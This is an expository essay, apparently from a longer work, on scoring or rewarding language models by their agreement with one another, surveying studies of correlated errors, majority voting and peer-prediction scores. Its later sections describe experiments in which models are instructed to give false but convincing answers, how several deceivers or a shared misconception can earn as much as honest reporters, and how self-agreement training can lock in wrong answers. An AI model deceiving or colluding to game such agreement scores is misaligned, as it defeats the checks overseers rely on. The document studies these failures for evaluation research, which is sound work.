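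Renaming the files would also defeat a policy based on file numbers, and rewording a question would defeat one based on a hash of its text. But the company can't change a scan so much that the copies no longer recognize the old machine's films without also destroying what it wants them to judge. It can't remove the effect of a misconception this way either, for the same reason. Copies that take every ragged edge for a sign of cancer will see the ragged edge in every version of the scan that still shows the growth, and will make the same mistake whatever the question or the order of the answers.

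## How often language models make the same mistake

Most payers will probably have several samples from one model, a few models from one developer, or models from different developers, rather than ten exact copies of one reporter. Paying for agreement rewards these reporters for shared mistakes, so it matters how many they share. Researchers have measured this on tests with known answers.

### Counting shared mistakes

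*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. Identical copies of a model score 100%. The share of all questions on which two models agree is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly by being right.

If a question has k options and one is right, two unrelated models that each pick a wrong option at random will pick the same one 1/(k − 1) of the time. That is a third of the time with four options and a ninth with ten, so a 40% rate of matching errors is close to chance on a four-option test but far above it on a ten-option test.

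This baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last, two models with unrelated errors will choose the same option 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time when both are wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this. For each pair of models and each question, they calculate how often two wrong answers from the other models they tested coincide, and they base their chance rate on that.

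A wrong option may be popular because many models have the same misconception. The stricter baseline, which corrects for popularity, then removes a real shared error. That correction is right for someone asking whether two particular models are unusually alike. Someone paying for agreement should also look at the uncorrected rate, because a wrong answer that every model gives earns money for all of them.

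On yes/no questions two wrong answers are always the same, so this rate is no use. The usual measure is error correlation. Each model gets a 1 for every question it answers wrongly and a 0 for every question it answers correctly, and the error correlation is the correlation between the two lists. In the scan example it equals r, the share of draws that the two readers have in common. The payment formula 0.18 + 0.32r also holds for any two readers who are 80% accurate and say "yes" half the time, if r is replaced by their error correlation. This is true whether their errors fall on the same scans because they share a textbook or because some scans are hard for everybody.

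Many studies convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent reporters,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives an example in which eight attempts by one model, with a correlation of 0.3, count as 2.6 independent votes. As the number of reporters grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand reporters count as about ten.

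### Repeated samples from one model

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open-weight models to 529 questions asking for rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty samples were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the samples had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

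In the same data, subtracting a model's average error on a question within a single run of the experiment leaves two samples' errors almost uncorrelated, with a correlation between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model. (Subtracting only the average over all runs leaves a correlation of up to 0.65, because some models' runs used different prompts and samples from the same run share the prompt's effect.) So samples from one run behave like the copies that each gave a preferred answer with some independent slips. Averaging cancels the slips but not the error in the preferred answer.

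Correlations are lower in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), where ten agents running on the same model forecast 50 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.679, with 0.833 for Mistral models, 0.682 for GLM4 and 0.588 for Llama. The ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent, though the margin of error on the group's figure was 5.2 points.

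Samples from one model can also agree strongly on wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs by 53 members of a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the shared answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, and it was slightly more accurate.

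How often a model's samples agreed still correlated positively with whether their majority answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 in every comparison. The correlation was weakest for the model whose samples agreed most. A newer model family showed a similar pattern in a second test, which used only ten samples per question. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% self-agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

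Sampling and prompt settings also affect shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model tends to get groups of questions right or wrong together, as it would if they required the same knowledge and the model lacked it. Independent samples from one model showed no such pattern. The pattern appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A payer who runs every reporter with the same prompt may therefore add shared errors.

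### Models from one developer and from several

Kim and colleagues have the largest comparison of different models. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a set of résumés that they had models rate:

| Data | Models | Items | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42.3% | 12.7% |
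| Résumés matched to jobs | 20 | 1,800 pairs | not applicable | not applicable |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm made the same mistake more often than they would have by choosing at random. On a scale where 0 is the rate expected from random choice and 1 is the rate for identical copies, the average pair is at 0.40 on Helm and 0.34 on Hugging Face. Part of this excess arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, whereas random choice makes them all equally likely.

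On Hugging Face, two models gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and another 7.6 points more often if they shared an architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5.0 points more often on Hugging Face. Buying the best model from each of several developers may therefore bring less variety than the number of developers suggests.

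Some models with different names were practically copies of each other. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A payer who hired them as two independent reporters would have had reporters very close to the 80%-accurate copies in the scan example.

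Unlike the study of 349 models, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models of one family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than other pairs. They had only 105 pairs, though, and an effect of a few points is much easier to find among 349 models. Both studies found that different models make correlated errors. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the error correlation between estimates from different models was 0.591. That is well below the 0.906 for samples of one model, but thirty estimates from different models would still be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

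*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about how two sentences relate. The nine were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.33 to 0.44. Put together with the earlier figures:

| Reporters | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, any number | Any | 1 | 1 |
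| 30 samples of one model | Estimating quantities | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| 10 samples of one model | Forecasting | 0.679 | 1.4 |
| 30 answers from different models | Estimating quantities | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| 9 models from seven families | Judging sentences | 0.33–0.44 | 2.0–2.5 |

The tasks differ, so the rows can't be compared exactly. But in both studies that measured samples of one model, the samples were closer to copies than to independent reporters. In the scan example, a reader who became perfectly accurate earned less than before once r was above 0.375. If the correlations in the table carried over to such a task, most of these groups would be above 0.375.

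Tieman and Markou tested 38 newer models, including GPT-5.6, running each five times on questions from ten benchmarks. They took the pairs of runs in which at least one answer was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They subtracted the rate they expected by chance and rescaled the result, so that 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 means the most possible.

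They also wanted to predict, without using the test answers, which pairs of models would fail together. They took 50 responses by each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a file-compression program. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share patterns. Part of the saving comes from using the same characters equally often, so the researchers also compressed scrambled versions and removed the part of the saving that those explained.

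Model pairs with more distinct writing patterns shared fewer failures, with a rescaled score of 0.086 against 0.167 for the pairs whose patterns were most alike. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distinctness and shared failures was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The result depends on the scrambled-text correction. Without it, the correlation was +0.101, allowing for accuracy alone. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a group's answers.

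Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. To estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, he shuffled the letters of each model's wrong answers among the questions. This accounts for a model's preference for certain letters, but not for a wrong answer that is tempting on a particular question.

| GPT-4.1 compared with | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate | Chance | p-value |
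|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The result for Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. With 12 shared errors, the test could easily miss a real difference. The three comparisons also use the same questions and GPT-4.1 answers, so they are not independent.

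### Forecasts and the law

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, older models from three developers, for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions that had already been resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and leaving out questions whose outcomes they had probably seen in training barely changed this (0.78). Spiro concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise".

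The correlation of 0.77 can't support that conclusion. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters give forecasts that average 0.65 when the event happens and 0.35 when it doesn't, with independent scatter (standard deviation 0.2). Their forecasts are independent given the outcome, but the correlation of their errors is 0.1225 / 0.1625 = 0.75. Their mean squared error is 0.16, about the same as Claude's. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore roughly what we would expect from models this accurate, even if they had no tendency to make the same mistakes. The résumé ratings of Kim and colleagues have the same problem, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings.

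The models' common lean is better evidence. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Spiro suggests that models picked up such biases from people. Human forecasters on the same platform showed a similar pattern of errors across topics before ChatGPT's release, but the comparison covers only five topics. Correlated agreement would pay nothing extra for a lean that is equally strong on every question, like that of the cautious scan readers.

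The highest rate of shared errors comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

If 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance rate is above one third and depends on how many models fail. The share is 100% by definition when only one model fails, and it averages 63% when three models guess among the wrong options. The 87% still points to strongly shared errors on questions that many models missed, but it isn't comparable with the 60% on Helm.

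Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits the finding that accurate models resemble each other but supports it only weakly, because the measure also counts matching right answers, and two accurate models share many of those.

### When the test is at fault

Some shared "mistakes" are errors in the answer key. Suppose a four-option test has the wrong key on 3% of its questions, and good models give the true answer to those questions. The models are then marked wrong for giving the same answer. Suppose also that when two models both make a real error, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time, as they would by chance. Two models that miss the same 30% of the questions will then give the same "wrong" answer on 40% of those. Two better models that miss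 the same 6% will do so on 67%. The better pair looks much more alike, although real errors coincide only by chance in both pairs.

This could account for some of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Kim and colleagues mention a related possibility, that some wrong answers are closer to being right and so better models choose them more often.

The effect of faulty answer keys seems to vary. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible key errors. Removing these changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so faulty keys were not its main cause. They could matter more in Ding's small sample of 46 questions. All four models missed six of these questions, which are half of the 12 that GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 both got wrong. On one of the six, the key was B and every model answered D. Ding says that a minority of GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabeled.

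After several rounds of expert review, the Colombian benchmark still contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Other questions that nearly every model failed were about a document that the models didn't have, or a court ruling too recent for their training data. Shared failures on these questions are weak evidence of shared misconceptions.

The order of the options can also produce shared errors. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though with wide margins of error. The model chose the same answer content after the shuffle on only 35% of the questions, and the full GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Ali found across 24 models that the largest common pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The pattern that remained without this effect was only marginally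 significant and came partly from two pairs of near-duplicate models. Ali was looking for groups of questions that fail together, which is narrower than whether two models choose the same wrong answer. A payer can remove letter preferences by shuffling the options separately for each reporter, as Chen and colleagues did with rankings.

### Majority votes

Taking the majority answer is the simplest way to use agreement without paying for it. If reporters make errors independently and are right more often than not, a large enough majority is almost always right. Correlated errors can make the majority less reliable, and how much less depends on what causes the correlation.

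*Odds Law* (2026) gives a precise condition for yes/no votes. Suppose the voters' errors are independent once one knows some factor they share, such as the kind of scan. As their number grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the shared factor pushes each voter's accuracy below one half. Two groups of readers with 80% average accuracy show the difference:

- On half of the scans each reader is right 95% of the time, and on the other half 65%. The error correlation is 0.14, and a large majority is right on nearly every scan.
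- On three quarters of the scans every reader is right, and on the rest each is right only 20% of the time. The error correlation is 0.75, and a large majority is wrong on 25% of scans, which is worse than a single reader.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses another statistical model to derive the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the group grows. In this model, each voter errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the scores share a common part. If each voter is 80% accurate, the majority's error rate approaches about 6% when the correlation between scores is 0.3, and 16% when it is 0.7. When the correlation is 1, the voters are identical and the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single voter.

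Voting works better on open questions than on yes/no ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that wrong answers to open questions can scatter over many values, so the right answer can be the most common one even if fewer than half of the samples give it. Ding's data show some of this scatter on AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, where models' confident errors were often spread over more than one wrong number.

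On the Colombian questions, the majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 75% for the average model. Fifteen voters with that average accuracy and independent errors would have a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors greatly reduced the majority's accuracy. The vote still beat all but four of the models, but a payer without an answer key doesn't know which four.

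Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer. But if fifteen models chose at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

Other attempts to improve accuracy by using a group of models have had similar results. The panel in *Nine Judges* did not meaningfully outperform its best judge. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams made of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving each copy a different strategy for contest mathematics, in the hope that their errors would differ, didn't work.

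When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of models read one another's estimates and revise their own, the spread within a team shrank by 93% after three rounds, but the error that the members shared did not change. Anyone who used agreement as a score or a training reward would have seen a large improvement, even though the answers were hardly more accurate.

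## What happened when agreement was used to score language models

Researchers have also used agreement between language models as a score, and in one case as a reward for training. The results look good, but most of the experiments put a dishonest model among honest ones, which is easier to handle than a mistake that all the reporters share.

Suppose four participants answer a question. The honest ones all give the right answer, and the deceivers all give the same false one. Each participant's score is the fraction of the other three who gave the same answer.

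| Deceivers among the four | An honest participant earns | A deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 |

A participant who lies alone loses, but three who give the same false answer, whether they are lying or mistaken, earn as much as three who honestly give the correct one. An experiment can expose a shared error only if someone compares the scores with known answers and the tasks include some that most reporters get wrong.

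### Scoring answers by how well they predict one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps another model to predict somebody else's answer. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question, usually with their reasoning.
2. One participant serves as the source and another as the target. A separate model, the expert, reads the question and the source's answer. The program records the probability that the expert then gives to the target's exact answer.
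3. The program records the same probability when the expert hasn't seen the source's answer.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. The program repeats this for all pairs of participants and all experts.

This method pays by mutual information, with a language model in place of the table of probabilities. In the scan example, an ideal expert would pay an honest reader 0.44 bits when her peer agrees and −0.64 bits when he disagrees, for an average of 0.096 bits. Identical copies would earn 1 bit every time.

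Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Under this assumption, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The proof uses information monotonicity, so the result holds regardless of why the answers are alike.

Theorem 2 drops the shared beliefs. It treats each model's beliefs as an independent draw from one population and assumes two limits on how much they vary. I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can change the probability of another's, and L₀ limits how far two members of the population can disagree about how likely an answer is. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by lying alone, provided that the number of experts and the number of participants are both at least

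16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log[ (I₀ + L₀)/ε + (number of possible answers)/δ ].

Qiu and his co-authors give the example of a four-option question on which nobody puts any option below 1%. Both limits are then about ln 97 = 4.57. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7,500 experts and as many participants, while the main experiments used four participants and one expert. (The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so smaller groups may also work. The proof mentions a version with ε² in place of ε, which would require more.)

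Theorem 2 assumes variety in what the models believe about each other's answers. This variety makes it harder to tailor a lie to one expert's known beliefs, but it doesn't make the participants' errors independent. Thousands of models that had all learned the same misconception could satisfy the assumption. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone. In slides about the work, they propose large and diverse groups as a defense against collusion, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

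The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, and the scoring program had no access to the correct answers. In the main tests of deception, all participants were the same model, with some instructed to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. When the participants were much larger than the expert, scores from an expert with 135 million parameters identified the honest participants better than direct quality ratings by a judge with 7 billion. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times their size.

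Qiu and colleagues explain a weak expert's advantage by comparing it to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone learns little from an informant, but one who can't must rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage. By the same reasoning, a source that makes the same mistake as the target also helps a weak expert predict the target's answer.

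They also ran many tests with just two participants, one honest and one deceptive, and the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. A majority can't explain this result, but the theory doesn't predict it either. The ratio of the two probabilities in the algorithm equals P(both answers) / (P(first answer) × P(second answer)), which is the same whichever participant is the source. An ideal expert would therefore give both participants the same score for predicting each other. The honest participant's advantage must come from how real models' predictions differ from an ideal expert's, or from details of the setup.

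The comparison with correct answers is less encouraging. For participants between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was:

| Size of expert or judge | Mutual predictability | Direct rating by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, higher scores went to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to correlating a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. But that can't turn a positive correlation negative, and a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of 0.80. The researchers suggest choosing an expert by testing several on tasks with known answers, so a payer would still need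 some trusted labels.

The correlation between scores and accuracy, both averaged over whole domains, was 0.50 overall. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and biology, 0.33 outside science and mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Popular misconceptions that the participants share could produce the negative correlation in general knowledge, but so could chance, if that category contains few domains.

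Their closest test of a joint error used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, with one, two or three told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers earned more than the honest copies when there were two or three of them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies earned more against two deceivers, and the results were mixed against three. The deceivers had no way to agree on a lie, although copies of one model may often choose the same one. A shared misconception would make their false answers more alike, and so easier to predict from one another.

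### Paying models to judge answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, reward models for judging whether another model's answers are correct, rather than scoring the answers directly. One model, the generator, answers each question after being told whether to answer correctly or incorrectly. Three others, the discriminators, each judge whether the answer is correct.

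The payment is determinant mutual information. The program splits a batch of eight questions into two halves and, for each pair of discriminators, makes a table for each half of how often each combination of verdicts occurs. The payment is the determinant of one table times the determinant of the other. If two discriminators accept the same two answers and reject the same two in each half, both determinants are 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and each discriminator earns 16 from the other. They still earn 16 if the answers they accept are wrong and the ones they reject are right. If one of them accepts everything, both earn nothing.

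Each discriminator starts with some probability of saying "correct" about each answer. The program adjusts these probabilities by online mirror descent. It multiplies the probability of each verdict by e raised to 0.1 times the rate at which the payment rises with that probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It does this ten times per batch. The generator's probabilities change similarly, and the generator is rewarded when the majority verdict matches its instruction. The models' weights never change, and the updates for all the tests took less than 20 seconds. The discriminators don't read the questions again, so any gain in accuracy comes from recombining their first judgments.

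Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume that the discriminators' signals are conditionally independent given the truth. Their only justification is that the discriminators are "instantiated independently and process inputs separately". This prevents the models from copying each other, but not from making the same mistake. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B. One discriminator was the same model, another was a closely related Qwen model trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, and the third was a separate DeepSeek model.

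They tested the method on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table compares the majority verdict after the updates with the best discriminator beforehand and with the best of four other ways of choosing an answer:

| Test | Best discriminator before | Best other method | Majority after updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
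| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gain on MMLU was eight points over the best discriminator. The two weaker discriminators gained most. On MMLU, the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek outputs rose from 42% to 69%, close to the level of the others. The paper describes Qwen2.5-7B as the weakest at the start, but its results show that model was the strongest on three of the four tests. The improvement would be expected when reporters with partly independent errors move toward the answers they share.

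GPQA is the test where most of the reporters are wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues count it among their successes because accuracy rose by more than four points. But random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, and the majority's answer was still right slightly less often than that after the updates. The discriminators earned payments for agreeing with each other throughout.

In a printed example of eight ARC questions, all three discriminators at first rejected a correct answer, that a tree removing a gas from the air is a relationship between a living and a nonliving thing. After the updates, all three accepted it. All three had also accepted a wrong answer, that a mouse running from a coyote is an example of learned behavior, and two of them still accepted it after the updates. The payment depends only on the verdicts, so it cannot favor the truth when they are all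 the same. Six of the generator's eight answers were right, so a general drift toward accepting answers would also have corrected the first mistake and left the second.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the discriminators' strategies converge to a "unique" truthful equilibrium. The equilibrium can be unique only close to the starting point, because swapping all the verdicts gives another equilibrium with the same payments. They assume that the models start near a truthful strategy and stay near it during the updates. That assumption is reasonable on ARC-Easy but has little support on GPQA.

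### Asking whether two texts have the same source

The two systems so far used questions with correct answers. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) tested a score for tasks such as summarizing an article, translating a passage or reviewing a paper. A language model, the critic, reads two responses and rates how clearly they come from the same source. Some pairs do, and others are shuffled so that the two responses come from different sources. The score is the share of real pairs the critic recognizes minus the share of shuffled pairs it wrongly accepts.

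A follow-up paper, *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), explains why this difference measures shared information. The difference can't exceed the total-variation mutual information of the responses, which is half of Kong and Schoenebeck's sum of absolute differences (0.18 in the scan example), and a perfect critic reaches that limit. The critic thus takes the place of the Δ table in determining which pairs of long texts count as a match.

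Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation because it is easier to certify than ordinary mutual information. Suppose a payer wants a guaranteed lower bound from N pairs of responses, without assuming anything about their distribution, even if an adversary arranges the responses to make the estimate as misleading as possible. Let M = 2kN², where 1/k is an extra chance of failure that the payer accepts. No bound can then reliably exceed 1 − 1/M for total variation or ln M for mutual information. Total variation is never more than 1, so its limit barely restricts the bound even when N is small. The limit for mutual information rises by only two bits each time the number of pairs doubles.

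This theorem is about how much information a sample can prove, and that information may be about a shared mistake. Robertson and Koyejo's argument that agents don't gain by gaming the score assumes, like earlier arguments, that each agent alters only its own signal and that agents share no source of randomness. They note that the link between score and quality can fail if agents add "shared but unhelpful overlap" to their responses.

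The experiments used about 30 prompts per task to instruct OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Some were for a faithful response, and others for a change of style, a distortion or minimal effort. The same model was also the critic and the ordinary judge, which chose the better of two responses. The experiments measured success by AUC, here the chance that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a faithful response paired with a distorted or careless one. A value of 0.5 means the score separates the two kinds of pair no better than chance.

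Across nine sets of translations and summaries, the total-variation score reached an AUC between 0.70 and 0.77. For reviews of scientific papers it was 0.54. Robertson and Koyejo then attacked the scores on one of the nine, summaries of Reddit posts, by altering the text without changing its content:

| Change to the responses | Total-variation score | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.541 |
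| Reversed upper and lower case | 0.708 | 0.520 |
| Uniform format | 0.746 | 0.537 |
| Constant padding | 0.760 | 0.535 |
| Inserted patterns | 0.716 | 0.505 |

The total-variation score remained well above the judge's under every attack. But the judge was already close to chance before the attacks and lost at most 0.04, while the total-variation score lost up to 0.06. The test also favors a score that compares two responses over a judge that picks the better one. When Robertson and Koyejo instead compared the average scores of good and bad agents, a judge that could read the source separated the two groups clearly in nine of ten tasks, and more clearly than the total-variation score in two of them.

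The AUC test counts a response as faithful if its prompt asked for faithfulness, without comparing the response with a correct answer. A misreading that GPT-4o-mini makes in all its faithful summaries would therefore count in favor of the score. Nearly all the peers were samples of this model. On a set of news articles, its faithful summaries scored 0.702, while summaries written by people scored 0.636. The human summaries may contain less detail, but a score that rewards resemblance to GPT-4o-mini would also rank them lower.

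On the same articles, summaries with invented conspiracy theories scored 0.623, almost as high as the human summaries, while summaries with altered facts scored only 0.371. A conspiracy theory about an article can keep its names, places and events, and the critic checks for shared details like these. The judge did worse, giving the conspiracy theories 0.703 and the human summaries 0.234 even with access to the article.

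The method also needs many comparisons. With 30 agents there are 870 ordered pairs per item, and the whole study took 4.35 million calls to the critic.

### Which experiments could have caught a shared error

| System | Reporters | Comparison with known answers | What happened when most reporters were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual predictability | Mostly copies of one model; one check with three model families | Yes, in some tests | A majority of deceivers earned more with a 7-billion-parameter expert |
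| Peer Elicitation Games | Three small models, two of them related | Yes | On GPQA, accuracy stayed below guessing |
| Total-variation score | GPT-4o-mini with about 30 prompts | No | Robertson and Koyejo didn't test this |

All three systems have some resistance to a lone deceiver. There is less evidence on joint errors, and it is unfavorable to the systems. The check with three model families (Llama, Gemma and Mistral), for example, included as many deceivers as honest participants. The scores still picked out the honest answers, so the method can do more than reward the larger group. But the deceivers were again following instructions to lie, so the check did not test a mistake that honest models from all three families would make.

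A later comparison confirms the advantage over ordinary judges, with the same limitation. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested scores of this kind on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They removed information from responses, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and checked that scores fell. They also manipulated responses without adding information, for instance by appending empty filler, and checked that scores didn't rise. Judges agreed best with human ratings but were easy to manipulate, while scores based on mutual information were more robust. The most reliable was a new one that compares texts statement by statement. (Some of these researchers had designed two of the older scores in the comparison.)

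Each test changed one response and left the reference unchanged, so it again examined a single deceptive reporter. Xu and colleagues also assume that the response and the reference are independent once the *task* is known, which is weaker than assuming independence given the truth. Two separate samples from one model satisfy this assumption even if the model always misreads a certain kind of article, because both misreadings follow from the article. The score then counts the misreading as information about the task.

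*JuryProbe* (2026) examined joint errors directly by giving panels of model judges false claims to check without any reference text. For its two main sets of claims, it reports correlations of 0.40 and 0.37 between the judges' failures to spot a false claim. All the judges missed the same claim 3.1 and 18.1 times as often as independent judges would have. For a third set the ratio was 54.6, but the judges unanimously missed a false claim only 0.3% of the time, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that unanimous failures are common.

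Using judges from several companies may not reduce their correlation much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines the common practice of keeping a training example only if enough judges agree on it. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones produced the most independent and most accurate combination.

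*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that all the models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor". No agreement score can solve this part of the problem. On the Colombian law questions, 15 models failed together on many items. Manrique and colleagues likewise conclude that more reliable answers must come from better models or from source documents, because consensus can't supply them.

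### Training a model on its own agreement

According to the theory, a participant who lies while others are honest earns less. Training is different when the participants are copies of one model, because a training step changes the weights they all use and so changes every copy at once.

Suppose that a model answers a question with one wrong answer 45% of the time, the correct answer 40% of the time, and another wrong answer 15% of the time. A developer rewards each sample for matching another sample of the same model, so the expected rewards are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward) and rescales, the next probabilities are 47.8%, 40.4% and 11.8%. The correct answer gains a little at first because the rarest answer loses probability. But the leading wrong answer now earns a larger reward, and after two more steps the probabilities are 55%,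 39% and 6%. Further training moves the leading wrong answer toward 100%.

If the correct answer had started with 45%, it would have gone to 100% instead. So over many questions, the model's accuracy ends up matching that of a majority vote of its original samples. Accuracy rises on questions where the model's errors are scattered and falls on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

Subtracting agreement across different tasks doesn't change which answer scores highest if the answers A to D are equally common overall, because the same amount is subtracted for each. Mutual predictability also favors the most common answer when the expert can't answer the question itself. Suppose the expert gives each of four options a probability of 25%, then raises the option the source chose to 70% and lowers the others to 10% each. The source scores ln 2.8 = 1.03 when the target gives the same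 answer and ln 0.4 = −0.92 otherwise, so it scores highest on average by giving the most common answer.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that high agreement can be wrong only if a single wrong answer accounts for it. Errors usually seem to be concentrated in this way. On questions where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer typically made up between two thirds and three quarters of all wrong answers.

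Qiu and colleagues did train a model on mutual predictability, but not in this loop. They first spoiled Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive, and had the 135-million-parameter expert score them. For each question they paired the best-scoring answer with the worst-scoring one. They then trained the spoiled model on 120,000 pairs using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training, as measured against known answers, and worked better than training on a judge's direct ratings, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

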